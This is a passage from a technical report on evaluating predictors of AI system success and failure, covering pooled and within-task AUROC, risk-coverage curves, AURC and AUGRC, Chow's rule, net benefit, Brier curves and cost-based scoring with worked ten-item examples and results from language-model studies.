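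A third option, from medical statistics, is the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which Janes and Pepe introduced in 2009. As *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) explains, it averages the curves for different groups of patients, weighting each group by its share of the people who have the disease. With failure in place of disease, each task is weighted by its share of the failures. Bulut chose this weighting in advance for the reasoning probe. It gave 0.496 and pair weighting gave 0.515, neither clearly different from chance.

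Equal weighting describes the typical task, but it gives a task with two pairs as much influence as one with hundreds. On LiveClawBench, the 500 model-task combinations with both outcomes had only two pairs each. Pair weighting is usually more precise and fits the identity, so it is a sensible default. If the two weightings give very different results, the predictor probably works better on some tasks than others, which a single average hides.

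### Which baselines to report

A pooled AUROC is hard to interpret without the score of a predictor that uses only the task. If each task has repeated attempts, predicting each attempt from the success rate of the others shows what AUROC difficulty alone can give. If there is only one attempt per task, a model trained on the question's text, topic and known difficulty can serve instead. Bulut used such a model on a separate set of maths problems and got an AUROC of 0.83. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised it to 0.85, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.054 to +0.167, which is too wide to establish a gain or rule out a substantial one.

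The success rate of the other attempts at the same task is unsuitable for within-task comparisons, because leaving out a success lowers the rate and leaving out a failure raises it. In the Django example, successful attempts at the easier task would score 8/9 and the failed one would score 9/9. Every failure would outrank every success at the same task, so the within-task AUROC would be 0 and the pooled AUROC would fall from 0.90 to 0.81. The right reference for within-task AUROC is still 0.5.

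For data from several systems, the equivalent baseline is each system's average success rate. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) compared their predictors of which agents would solve new coding tasks with this baseline, and checked that the predictors beat it by more than chance would explain.

The Brier score needs the same baselines. On LiveClawBench, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reports a Brier score of 0.103 for a predictor based only on the same model's other runs on the task. Adding information from the entire current run raised the pooled AUROC from 0.894 to 0.923 but left the Brier score at 0.103. The paper recommends publishing the within-task AUROC and the share of same-task pairs next to any pooled figure. It also recommends comparing any policy for stopping runs with one that uses the same budget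 to choose better tasks.

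## Selective risk and risk-coverage curves

A *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate among accepted inputs (selective risk) against the share of inputs accepted (coverage) as the threshold falls. Unlike either axis of a ROC curve, selective risk depends on the base rate, so a user who can tolerate a given error rate can read from the curve what share of inputs they can accept. These are its points for the ten-item example.

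| Threshold | Coverage | Failures accepted | Selective risk | Accepted failures as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 30% | 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 40% | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 1 | 17% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 70% | 2 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 80% | 3 | 38% | 30% |
| 0.30 | 90% | 3 | 33% | 30% |
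| 0.10 | 100% | 4 | 40% | 40% |

Accepting more inputs can lower the risk, as the first section showed. Here the risk falls from 33 per cent at 30 per cent coverage to 17 per cent at 60 per cent coverage. A single failure moves the curve most on the left, where the user has accepted few inputs.

The *accuracy-rejection curve* plots accuracy among accepted inputs against the share of inputs rejected. It is the risk-coverage curve flipped vertically and horizontally, so it contains the same information.

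### Coverage at fixed risk

*Coverage at fixed risk* is the largest coverage whose selective risk stays within the user's error tolerance. In the table it is 60 per cent for a tolerance of 20 per cent, and 20 per cent for a tolerance of 10 per cent. Liang and colleagues list it as coverage at a given accuracy, and the PredictaBoard benchmark uses it under the name "predictably valid region". Calculating it requires checking every coverage, because a user who lowered the threshold only until the risk first exceeded 20 per cent would stop after two items and miss the other four.

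Franc and colleagues derived the best rule for a user who knows the true probabilities. The rule accepts inputs in order of increasing risk until their average risk reaches the user's tolerance, so the last inputs accepted can be riskier than the tolerance. If the ten predictions were exactly right, the top six would have an average success probability of 0.80. A user with a 20 per cent tolerance could accept all six, including item 6 with its 40 per cent chance of failure, whereas a rule that accepts only predictions of 0.80 or more would stop at four. A router benefits from the extra coverage. Someone responsible for each failure may prefer the stricter rule, because limiting the average risk does not limit the risk of any one accepted input.

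The system's accuracy also limits what a predictor can achieve. If a system succeeds on a share p of inputs, even a perfect ranking can't give an accuracy above p/c at coverage c. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, applied this limit to language models that diagnose diseases from a patient's recorded findings. Eight small open models put the right disease first in at most 4.6 per cent of ultra-rare cases. If a clinic accepted a model's diagnoses in a tenth of those cases, at most 46 per cent of the accepted diagnoses could be correct, whatever confidence score was used to select them. By the same reasoning, coverage at a tolerance t can't exceed p/(1 − t), which is 75 per cent for the ten items at a tolerance of 20 per cent.

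### AURC, excess AURC and AUGRC

A researcher comparing prediction methods often has no particular user in mind and averages over the whole curve. The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) is usually the mean of the selective risks after each item:

AURC = (1/n) Σ Rₖ

Rₖ is the error rate among the k items with the highest scores. In the example, the ten risks add up to 2.344, so their mean, the AURC, is 0.234. A lower AURC is better. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is 1 − AURC, or 0.766. *Operadic consistency* (2026) notes that this area equals the system's accuracy on average when the scores are random.

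Even a perfect ranking of the ten items has an AURC of 0.113, because a user can't reach high coverage without accepting failures. *Excess AURC* subtracts this minimum from the predictor's AURC, which leaves 0.122. Excess AURC still isn't comparable between systems with different success rates. In a large sample, random scores have an excess AURC of about 0.31 for a system that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and 0.05 for one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time. *Normalised AURC* therefore divides the predictor's excess AURC by that of random scores, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. The ten-item predictor gets 0.42. Some papers report one minus this figure, here 0.58, as the *prediction rejection ratio*.

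Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a different area. The last column of the table gives what they call *generalised risk*, the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. It equals selective risk times coverage, and it never falls as coverage grows. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage. The trapezoid rule, which joins the points with straight lines starting from zero, gives 0.14 for the ten items. Traub and colleagues derived a formula that confirms this:

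AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × (error rate)²

= 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.16 = 0.14

AUGRC is the probability that the system fails on a random input and that this input has a higher score than a second random input, counting ties as half. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and lower is better.

### The argument for AUGRC

Traub and colleagues begin from the premise that developers need a score covering all thresholds, because results at one threshold can mislead about a method in general. They set five requirements for such a score:

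- It reflects both the system's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
- It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- It measures ranking quality as AUROC does, by how many swaps separate the ranking from a perfect one.
- It works with any confidence score, including scores that aren't probabilities.
- It works with measures of error other than right or wrong.

AUROC ignores accuracy, and the Brier score needs probabilities, so neither qualifies. Their main objection to AURC, which they describe as the most widely used score of this kind, is that it gives too much weight to confident failures. Selective risk is the error rate on the inputs the user has already accepted. They argue that someone assessing a whole system should instead consider the chance that any given input, including one the system might later reject, leads to an undetected failure.

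AURC and AUGRC weight failures differently. A failure in position k adds (1/n)(1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n) to AURC, because it raises the error rate at its own coverage and every higher one. It adds (n − k + ½)/n² to AUGRC, using the trapezoid weights in Kuboyama (2026), *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*. With 1,000 items, a failure in the top position counts almost 11 times as much as one in the middle under AURC, and twice as much under AUGRC.

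Traub and colleagues constructed an example with 20 predictions in which the option with lower accuracy and lower AUROC gets the better AURC, because the other option has one very confident failure. They also compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets, and tests on 500 resamples suggested that chance did not explain the changes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one method had higher accuracy and higher AUROC than another but a worse AURC. Four of its 446 failures caused the main peaks in its curve up to 27 per cent coverage. The most confident failures of both methods were ambiguous or mislabelled photographs.

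These results show that the two areas often give different orders, but not that AUGRC's order is better. AURC improves whenever a success moves above a failure, or a failure becomes a success, and nothing else changes. It breaks the second requirement only if ranking quality means AUROC, as the third requirement stipulates. A user with a strict tolerance has good reason to reject that definition, because AUROC counts a misplaced pair the same at the top of the ranking as at the bottom. The mislabelled photographs are a stronger objection to AURC. When a good predictor is very confident of success but the record shows a failure, the record is relatively likely to be wrong, and AURC gives that item the most weight.

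For predictors of the same attempts by the same system, accuracy is fixed, so by the formula AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC does.

### Two predictors that AUROC can't separate

Suppose a system fails on 4 of 20 inputs. Predictor A puts one failure first and the other three last. Predictor B puts 12 successes first, then the four failures, then the remaining four successes.

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
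|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUGRC | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| AURC | 0.195 | 0.077 |
| Coverage at a 5% tolerance | 0% | 60% |
| Coverage at a 10% tolerance | 85% | 65% |

B has a much lower AURC than A. B is the right choice for a user who tolerates a 5 per cent risk, since A's lowest selective risk is 1 in 17, or 5.9 per cent, but the wrong choice for a user who tolerates 10 per cent. The failure at the top of A's list accounts for 92 per cent of A's AURC. If that failure were a grading mistake, A's ranking would be perfect, its AURC would fall to 0.016, and it would cover 85 per cent of inputs at a 5 per cent tolerance and 90 per cent at a 10 per cent tolerance.

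The same disagreement occurs in experiments. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), one rule for rejecting a classifier's outputs did better than the alternative at coverages of 50 to 70 per cent and worse at 80 per cent. It scored better on area under the curve, but a user who needed 80 per cent coverage should have chosen the other rule.

An area under the curve can replace a specific risk tolerance when a developer is screening many methods for users whose tolerances will vary widely. AUGRC suits the case where every accepted failure does equal harm and every coverage is equally plausible. AURC gives more weight to cautious users, but it depends on a few confident failures. Neither can replace coverage at fixed risk once the tolerance is known. For example, a system that succeeds 95 per cent of the time and has random scores gets an AUGRC of 0.025, as does one that succeeds 90 per cent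 of the time with an AUROC of 0.78. At a tolerance of 2 per cent, the more accurate system can be expected to cover no inputs, while the other may cover a useful share.

If users will work in only part of the range, the evaluator can restrict the area to that part. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for this. Restricting the range doesn't help when some errors are much worse than others. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, while one makes worse errors. It also constructs cases where the system with the lower utility has the better AURC.

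### Estimating the areas from a test set

In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2025), Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues treat the AURC of a test set as an estimate of the AURC for the whole population of inputs. In the population AURC, each failure has the weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs that score no higher. This weight averages 1 over all inputs but has no upper limit, so the most confident failures in a sample can have a large effect. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual estimate is generally biased. For example, when 40 per cent of inputs are failures, a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.113 on ten inputs but 0.094 on an unlimited number.

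They also prove that the error shrinks at a rate of √(ln n / n), only slightly slower than for an ordinary average. In tests on image and text classifiers with samples of 8 to 1,024 items, the usual estimate and a variant that replaces the sums of fractions with logarithms both approached the full test set's value as samples grew. A simpler approximation from Franc and colleagues stayed too low, and doubling it usually made it too high.

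Published figures also depend on conventions. All of these are defensible values for the same ten items.

| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| AURC, mean of the ten selective risks | 0.234 |
| AURC, logarithmic weights | 0.217 |
| AURC, trapezoid rule from 10% to 100% coverage | 0.214 |
| The same, divided by the width of that range | 0.238 |
| AUGRC, trapezoid rule | 0.14 |
| AUGRC, mean of the ten generalised risks | 0.16 |

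*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the rescaled trapezoid. The two versions of AUGRC differ by the error rate divided by 2n, and Kuboyama warns that this difference can change which system scores best. The gaps shrink with more data, but researchers should still calculate every figure in a comparison the same way.

Tied scores also need a rule. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, averages over all orders within each tied group, so that the order of rows in a file can't affect the result. This average includes coverages that no threshold can reach, since a threshold accepts either all of a tied group or none of it. Ties matter most when the score is a language model's stated confidence, because many inputs receive the same value.

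Pooling test sets causes the same problem for AURC as for AUROC. The Pap smear study recalibrated its predictions separately in each of five rounds of testing. According to the study, pooling predictions with different corrections can give an AURC appreciably different from the average of the five rounds' AURCs.

Kuboyama asked how many items a researcher must grade to find which of several classifiers would have the lowest AUGRC on a full test set. If two classifiers give the same answers and differ only in their confidence, their accuracy is equal without any grading, but their AUGRC depends on where the failures fall in each confidence ranking. Across 108 comparisons on nine datasets, grading 20 per cent of the items could not have settled the choice in 96, and even the best-chosen set had to include 56 to 57 per cent of the items on average. Choosing between confidence scores for image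 classifiers took 68 to 91 per cent of 10,000 grades, or 50 to 67 per cent if the researcher accepted a choice within 0.0005 of the best. For agents, each grade may require running a long task, so close comparisons take a lot of time and computation.

### What studies of language models report

Studies of language models often report AURC or its accuracy version beside AUROC. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses AURC because it summarises performance at every threshold. Yu and colleagues also report AUGRC for models they rewarded for agreement among correct answers and disagreement among wrong ones. For Llama, their training gave an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.767 for training on correctness alone. AUGRC was almost the same, at 0.210 and 0.212, largely because training on correctness alone made the model slightly more accurate. AUGRC alone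 would therefore not show the substantial difference in ranking.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a language model's calls to external software would be correct. Some incorrect calls, such as those that transfer money or delete data, can't be undone. The table compares two of their methods on four types of task combined, averaged over eight models. One uses the probability of the model's whole output, and the other uses semantic entropy over ten sampled outputs.

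| | Output probability | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised AURC (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Prediction rejection ratio, rejecting up to 30% (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The median difference in AUROC was 0.021 in favour of output probability, which chance could explain. Over the whole risk-coverage curve, output probability was clearly better. When the user rejected at most 30 per cent of calls, semantic entropy was slightly better, and it was ahead on all eight sets of tasks that the model could solve with the tools provided. Those sets overlap, so they are weaker evidence than eight separate tests would be. Semantic entropy gives its best score to every call on which all ten samples agree, so it can't separate right from wrong among the calls that look safest. This probably explains its poor AURC.

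Ye and colleagues also computed output probability over only the meaningful parts of a call, such as function names and values. This changed the median AUROC by at most 0.017, sometimes for the worse, but improved the rejection ratio on all ten sets of tasks. They expect deployed systems to operate at low rejection rates, which is reasonable for an assistant that has to handle most requests. But a bank that lets an agent make only the safest tenth of its transfers rejects the other nine tenths, and at high rejection rates these results favour output probability.

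Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, examined the low-coverage end of the curve for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On general-knowledge questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.844 for a Qwen model, but many answers tied at zero entropy and some of them were wrong. On biomedical questions, entropy-based scores for a Ministral model never brought selective risk below 15 per cent except at trivial coverage. Adding a probe trained to predict correctness lowered this minimum.

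They also chose thresholds on one set of questions and measured the error rate on another, for target error rates between 5 and 30 per cent. For Ministral, thresholds based on entropy alone missed the strict targets by a wide margin, while those based on the combined scores came closer. This test measures whether a user who picks a threshold in advance gets the error rate they asked for, which the area under a risk-coverage curve does not. A threshold with a statistical guarantee would address the same problem. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports AURC and also the coverage that one method with such a guarantee achieves at a target risk.

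A model trained to decline questions has one fixed coverage and one error rate instead of a curve, so it needs a different comparison. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) sets the threshold of a score-based method so that the method answers the same share of questions as the trained model, then compares their error rates. Otherwise, a model could appear safer because it answered fewer questions.

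## Decision costs, cost curves and net benefit

An error tolerance limits how many accepted inputs may fail, but it doesn't account for the cost of rejecting inputs that would have succeeded. A user who can compare that cost with the cost of accepting inputs that fail can work out the best threshold and whether the predictor is worth using.

Let the cost be 1 for an accepted error, c for a rejection, and 0 for an accepted success. The cost c covers whatever follows a rejection, such as the time a person needs to do the work instead. If an accepted error is as bad as five rejections, c is 0.2.

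### Chow's rule

For an input with success probability p, accepting costs 1 − p on average and rejecting costs c. Accepting is at least as cheap when

p ≥ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, named after the engineer who analysed the numeral reader. The threshold is 0.80 if c is 0.2, and 0.99 if c is 0.01. Over many inputs, the average cost is

cost per input = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × c

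In the ten-item example with c = 0.3, the threshold is 0.70 and the user accepts items 1 to 5. One of them fails, which costs 1, and the five rejections cost 0.3 each, for a total of 2.5, or 0.25 per item. Rejecting everything would cost 0.30 per item and accepting everything 0.40, so the predictor is worth using.

| c | Threshold | Items accepted | Failures accepted | Cost per item | Cost of rejecting all | Cost of accepting all |
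|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 4 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 6 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 7 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

At c = 0.2, using the predictor costs 0.22 per item, which is more than rejecting everything would cost. This is because of item 3, which failed after a prediction of 0.85. If its prediction had been below 0.80, the cost would have been 0.14 per item.

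Chow's rule treats the predictions as correct probabilities, so miscalibration can increase the decision cost. For instance, halving all ten predictions raises the cost per item at c = 0.5 from 0.35 to 0.50, which is worse than accepting everything.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers use a different formula to decide whether a prediction model is worth using. *Net benefit* counts the patients whom doctors rightly treat and subtracts a penalty for those they treat needlessly. For a success predictor, accepting an input takes the place of treating a patient. With n inputs and a threshold t = 1 − c,

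net benefit = (accepted successes)/n − (accepted failures)/n × t/(1 − t)

Compared with a rejection, an accepted success saves c and an accepted failure adds 1 − c. The penalty t/(1 − t) is the second amount divided by the first. At c = 0.3, the ten-item predictor accepts four successes and one failure, so its net benefit is 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.7/0.3, or 0.167. At c = 0.2, it accepts three successes and one failure, so its net benefit is 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.8/0.2, or −0.1.

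Rejecting everything has a net benefit of zero, so the verdicts match those from the costs. They have to match, because

net benefit = 1 − (cost per input)/c

A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold, usually with a line for each default policy: accept everything and reject everything. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, gives a simple condition for beating each of them:

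- The predictor beats rejecting everything if the success rate among accepted inputs is above t.
- It beats accepting everything if the success rate among rejected inputs is below t.

At c = 0.3, 80 per cent of the accepted items succeed and 40 per cent of the rejected ones do. The threshold of 70 per cent lies between them, so the predictor passes both tests. At c = 0.2, only 75 per cent of the accepted items succeed, which is below the threshold of 80 per cent.

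The first condition holds when selective risk is below c. A calibrated predictor meets this condition on average, but an overconfident one can fail it, especially when c is small. A predictor whose predictions are too low can have a lower net benefit than accepting every input. Hoessly points out that calibration is sufficient but not necessary to avoid these losses, because the success rates only need to fall on the right sides of the threshold. Because observed net benefit also varies by chance, he recommends showing confidence bands around the curve.

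AUROC is not enough to answer this question, because it doesn't depend on the user's threshold. Chi and Birbil (2026) note in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* that good overall calibration isn't enough either if the predictions are imprecise near the threshold. They therefore trained risk scores to maximise net benefit directly over a chosen set of thresholds.

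### Cost curves and Brier curves

Even a user who knew every outcome in advance would incur a cost of c for each input the system can't handle. Subtracting this unavoidable cost leaves the *regret*, which is c for each rejected success and 1 − c for each accepted failure. At c = 0.3, the ten-item predictor has a regret of (2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7)/10 = 0.13 per item.

At a fixed threshold, regret plotted against c is a straight line. Accepting the top two items gives a regret of 0.4c, because the user rejects four successes. Accepting the top six gives a regret of 0.1 for every c. In *Cost Curves*, Drummond and Holte (2006) recommend the *cost curve*, which follows the lowest of these lines at each point. They prefer it to the ROC curve partly because it can show confidence intervals and whether the difference between two classifiers is statistically significant. Their horizontal axis combines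 the costs with the base rate, but the same construction works with c alone.

*Brier Curves* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) argues that the cost curve is too optimistic because it assumes the user knows the best threshold for every cost. The best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. The paper's *Brier curve* shows the loss when the user takes the predicted probabilities at face value and sets the threshold from the cost, as in Chow's rule.

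| c | Regret with the best threshold (cost curve) | Regret with threshold 1 − c (Brier curve) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The gap between the curves shows how much recalibration could save at each cost. Among these values, the gap is zero at c = 0.4 and largest at c = 0.6. With only ten items, much of it is probably noise.

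Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) compared decision curves with Brier curves in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. They proved that, at any given threshold, the same model scores better on both curves. But the two curves' averages over several thresholds can favour different models, because the curves measure costs in different units. Brier curves fix the sum of the two misclassification costs, while decision curves fix the benefit of a correct positive decision. They found that each assumption holds only in special clinical situations, and they recommend working out the costs for the case at hand.

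Regret is in units of one accepted error, so averaging it suits a group of users who would be harmed equally by an error but burdened differently by a rejection. Net benefit is in units of one rejection, so averaging it suits users who pay the same for a human review but would suffer very different harm from an error. Reducing regret by 0.01 per input raises net benefit by 0.2 at c = 0.05, but by only 0.02 at c = 0.5. Averaging net benefit therefore gives much more weight to cautious users, who have a low c.

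### The Brier score as an average over costs

Suppose that c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the user follows Chow's rule. If an input with prediction p would succeed, the user rejects it whenever c is below 1 − p, with a regret of c. The average regret is

∫₀¹⁻ᵖ c dc = ½(1 − p)²

If the input would fail, the user accepts it whenever c is at least 1 − p, with a regret of 1 − c. The average is then

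∫₁₋ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = ½p²

Either way, the average regret is half the squared error, so over a whole dataset it is half the Brier score. For the ten items it is 0.097.

Whether the factor of one half appears depends on the units used for costs. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues double all the costs, which makes the area under their curve equal to the Brier score, while *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) leaves the costs unchanged and doubles the area. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, omit the half from their result, although it is needed with the costs they use. The factor doesn't affect which predictor scores best.

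The derivation also shows why the Brier score penalizes overconfidence so lightly. A c below 0.05 means that an accepted error is more than 20 times as bad as a rejection. In the ten-item example, this range contributes only 0.0015 to the Brier score of 0.1935, or less than 1 per cent. Changes that matter greatly to users whose c is in this range can therefore barely affect the score.

For example, suppose the prediction for item 3, which failed, rises from 0.95 to 0.99. The Brier score goes from 0.212 to 0.219. Before the change, a user with c = 0.02 rejects every item, at a cost of 0.02 per item. After it, the user accepts only item 3, and the cost rises to 0.118 per item, almost six times as much.

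Flores and colleagues explain that the logarithmic score is also an average of regret, but with each c weighted by 1/(c(1 − c)). Values of c near 0 and 1 therefore count more. In the ten-item example, values of c below 0.05 contribute about 5 per cent of the logarithmic score.

Even AUROC is an average of this kind if the predictor is calibrated. The predictor's scores then determine how much weight each cost gets, so AUROC may weight costs differently for two predictors being compared. Flores and colleagues, following the statistician David Hand, object that how bad an error is should depend on the user's circumstances, not on the model.

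### Costs, tolerances and coverage targets

Some users can't put errors and rejections on one scale. Franc and colleagues mention cases in which the two have different physical units. These users can set an error tolerance or a minimum coverage instead.

Franc and colleagues proved that the best rule in all three cases is a cutoff on the probability of failure, sometimes with a random choice among inputs exactly at the cutoff. With known costs, the cutoff is c, and it makes no difference how inputs exactly at the cutoff are handled. With a tolerance or a coverage target, the cutoff depends on the whole distribution of risks.

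Suppose the ten predictions were exactly right and the user's tolerance were 0.15. The first four items have an average risk of 0.125, and adding the fifth would raise it to 0.16. The best rule accepts the first four and accepts the fifth with probability two-thirds, which makes the expected number of errors exactly 15 per cent of the expected number of acceptances.

The shared form also lets users check what their tolerance implies. With a tolerance of 0.20, a user accepts item 6, whose risk is 0.40, but rejects item 7, whose risk is 0.50, and so acts as if c were between 0.40 and 0.50. That tolerance is far too loose for someone who thinks an error is ten times as bad as a rejection. They should use c = 0.1 and accept only the first two items, whose average risk is 0.075.

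### When the costs are uncertain

Scoring by cost requires a value for c, which few people know exactly, but they can often give a range. A user might accept at least three or four reviews to prevent one error, but no more than ten, which puts c roughly between 0.1 and 0.3. The evaluator can then plot cost or net benefit over that range and see whether one predictor is best throughout. If the best predictor changes within the range, the choice depends on c, and the user can see from the crossing points how precisely they need to estimate it.

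A single number for the range is also possible. Flores and colleagues developed a bounded Brier score, which averages regret over values of c between two limits a and b. In this report's terms, the evaluator

1. moves any prediction outside the range from 1 − b to 1 − a to the nearest end of that range,
2. calculates the Brier score,
3. subtracts the score that the outcomes themselves would get after the same treatment, and
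4. divides by 2(b − a) to get the average regret.

For c between 0.1 and 0.3, the ten-item predictor has an average regret of 0.126. Predicting 0.6 for every item leads the user to reject everything, which gives a slightly lower average regret of 0.120. But the constant prediction has a much worse ordinary Brier score.

The same reversal occurred in a medical example. Doctors disagree about whether a woman's predicted risk of breast cancer should reach 1.66 per cent or 3 per cent before they recommend a preventive drug. Flores and colleagues compared four models. One had a Brier score of 0.0415, worse than the others' 0.0263, but it had the lowest bounded score between those two thresholds, 0.000545 against 0.000662.

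Bounding the range of costs answers Assel and colleagues' 2017 criticism that the Brier score averages over costs no clinician would consider plausible, but the evaluator still has to justify the chosen range. The bounded score is also proper but not strictly proper, since a false report outside the range has no effect on it. A developer who expects the predictor to serve users with other costs should report the full score too.

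### Costs in tests of language models

Several recent studies score language models by decision cost, using costs that the researchers assumed rather than measured in a real organisation. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models one point for a right answer and none for declining, and deducted λ points for a wrong answer. This is Chow's problem with c = 1/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 9 points gives a threshold of 0.90. Although the prompts included the penalty, the models declined about as rarely when it was 100 as when it was small.

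The researchers then ignored the models' own decisions and applied Chow's rule to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average normalised score of every model. GPT-5-mini went from −0.537 to −0.087. But all ten averages were still below zero, the score for declining every question, because the rule can't make up for stated confidence that is much too high.

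*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested software that assigns IT support requests to teams. Having a person sort a ticket cost 1 and sending it to the wrong team cost 5, so c was 0.2 and the threshold from Chow's rule was 0.80. A simple text classifier trained on 33,486 tickets cost 0.763 per ticket when it handled all of them. When tickets below a confidence threshold went to a person instead, with the threshold chosen on separate graded tickets, the cost fell to 0.472 per ticket. Sending every ticket to a person would have cost 1 per ticket.

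The chosen threshold was 0.60, not 0.80. On the tickets used to choose it, the classifier's decision cost was 0.461 at 0.60 and 0.537 at 0.80. Tickets with predictions between 0.60 and 0.80 must therefore have gone to the right team more than 80 per cent of the time, so those predictions were too low. Choosing the threshold from graded data corrected for this without recalibrating the predictions.

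The language models did much worse in this test, though the prompts gave them only category names and at most 24 examples. After recalibration, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt sent every ticket to a person at the 0.80 threshold. Before recalibration, GPT-4o-mini, an older model, gave a confidence of 1.000 for every ticket in one of these combinations and was right 45.9 per cent of the time. Acting on that confidence would have cost 2.7 per ticket. Gupta also repeated the analysis of the trained classifier with 16 pairs of assumed costs, and the chosen policy beat both defaults in 14 of them.

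A predictor's coverage and selective risk can be converted to costs. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) studied Laya, a model that picks an answer from a list of options. With Laya's published confidences, a threshold meant to allow 10 per cent errors accepted 6.9 per cent of items, of which 13.0 per cent were wrong. After separate recalibration for different types of question, it accepted 46.3 per cent, of which 10.5 per cent were wrong. At c = 0.2, those results would cost 0.195 and 0.156 per item, compared with 0.20 for rejecting everything. Keeping the published confidences but using a separate threshold for each type would also cost 0.156.

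Other studies assume a cost without stating it. Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*, trained detectors to withhold a language model's wrong answers about legal cases. They report three measures:

- *CD-Gain* is the share of wrong answers that the detector withholds.
- *CD-Cost* is the share of right answers that it withholds.
- *Net-Gain* is the number of wrong answers withheld minus the number of right answers withheld, as a share of all valid answers.

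Net-Gain gives equal weight to withholding a right answer and letting a wrong one through, which amounts to c = 0.5. In law, a wrong answer will often be much worse than a referral to a lawyer. The table shows two detectors for Llama-8b's predictions of bail decisions, with costs calculated from the published coverage and accuracy.

| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| CD-Gain | 85.3% | 76.1% |
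| CD-Cost | 34.1% | 27.0% |
| Net-Gain | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Coverage | 43.4% | 51.8% |
| Selective risk | 15.5% | 21.1% |
| Cost per case at c = 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.206 |
| Cost per case at c = 0.1 | 0.124 | 0.158 |

The detectors have almost the same Net-Gain. At c = 0.2, however, only the first is better than referring every case to a lawyer, which costs 0.20. At c = 0.1, both are worse than referring every case.

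## Finite-sample guarantees on accepted errors

A user might pick the lowest threshold whose error rate on graded examples is within their tolerance. The error rate on new inputs is then likely to be higher, because this choice favours thresholds that did well on those examples by chance. Suppose a system fails on 10 per cent of inputs and the predictor's scores are random, so the true selective risk is 10 per cent at every threshold. A user with a tolerance of 5 per cent should accept nothing, but there is a 39 per cent chance that the 20 highest-scoring examples include at most one failure and so appear to meet the tolerance. If the user also checks the top 40, 60 and 80, the chance that at least one of the four sets appears to meet it is 44 per cent.

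Phillips and colleagues, whose entropy-based thresholds missed strict tolerances on new questions, summarise such results as *target calibration error*. It averages the gap between each tolerance t and the selective risk R(t) on the new questions:

target calibration error = average of |R(t) − t|

This measure penalizes a risk 3 points below the tolerance as much as one 3 points above it. A user who must not exceed the tolerance needs a procedure that limits the chance of doing so.

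### Certifying one threshold

Suppose the user fixes a threshold before seeing any grades. On fresh graded attempts it accepts m inputs, and k of them fail. If the true selective risk were above t, the chance of seeing so few failures would be at most

P(Bin(m, t) ≤ k)

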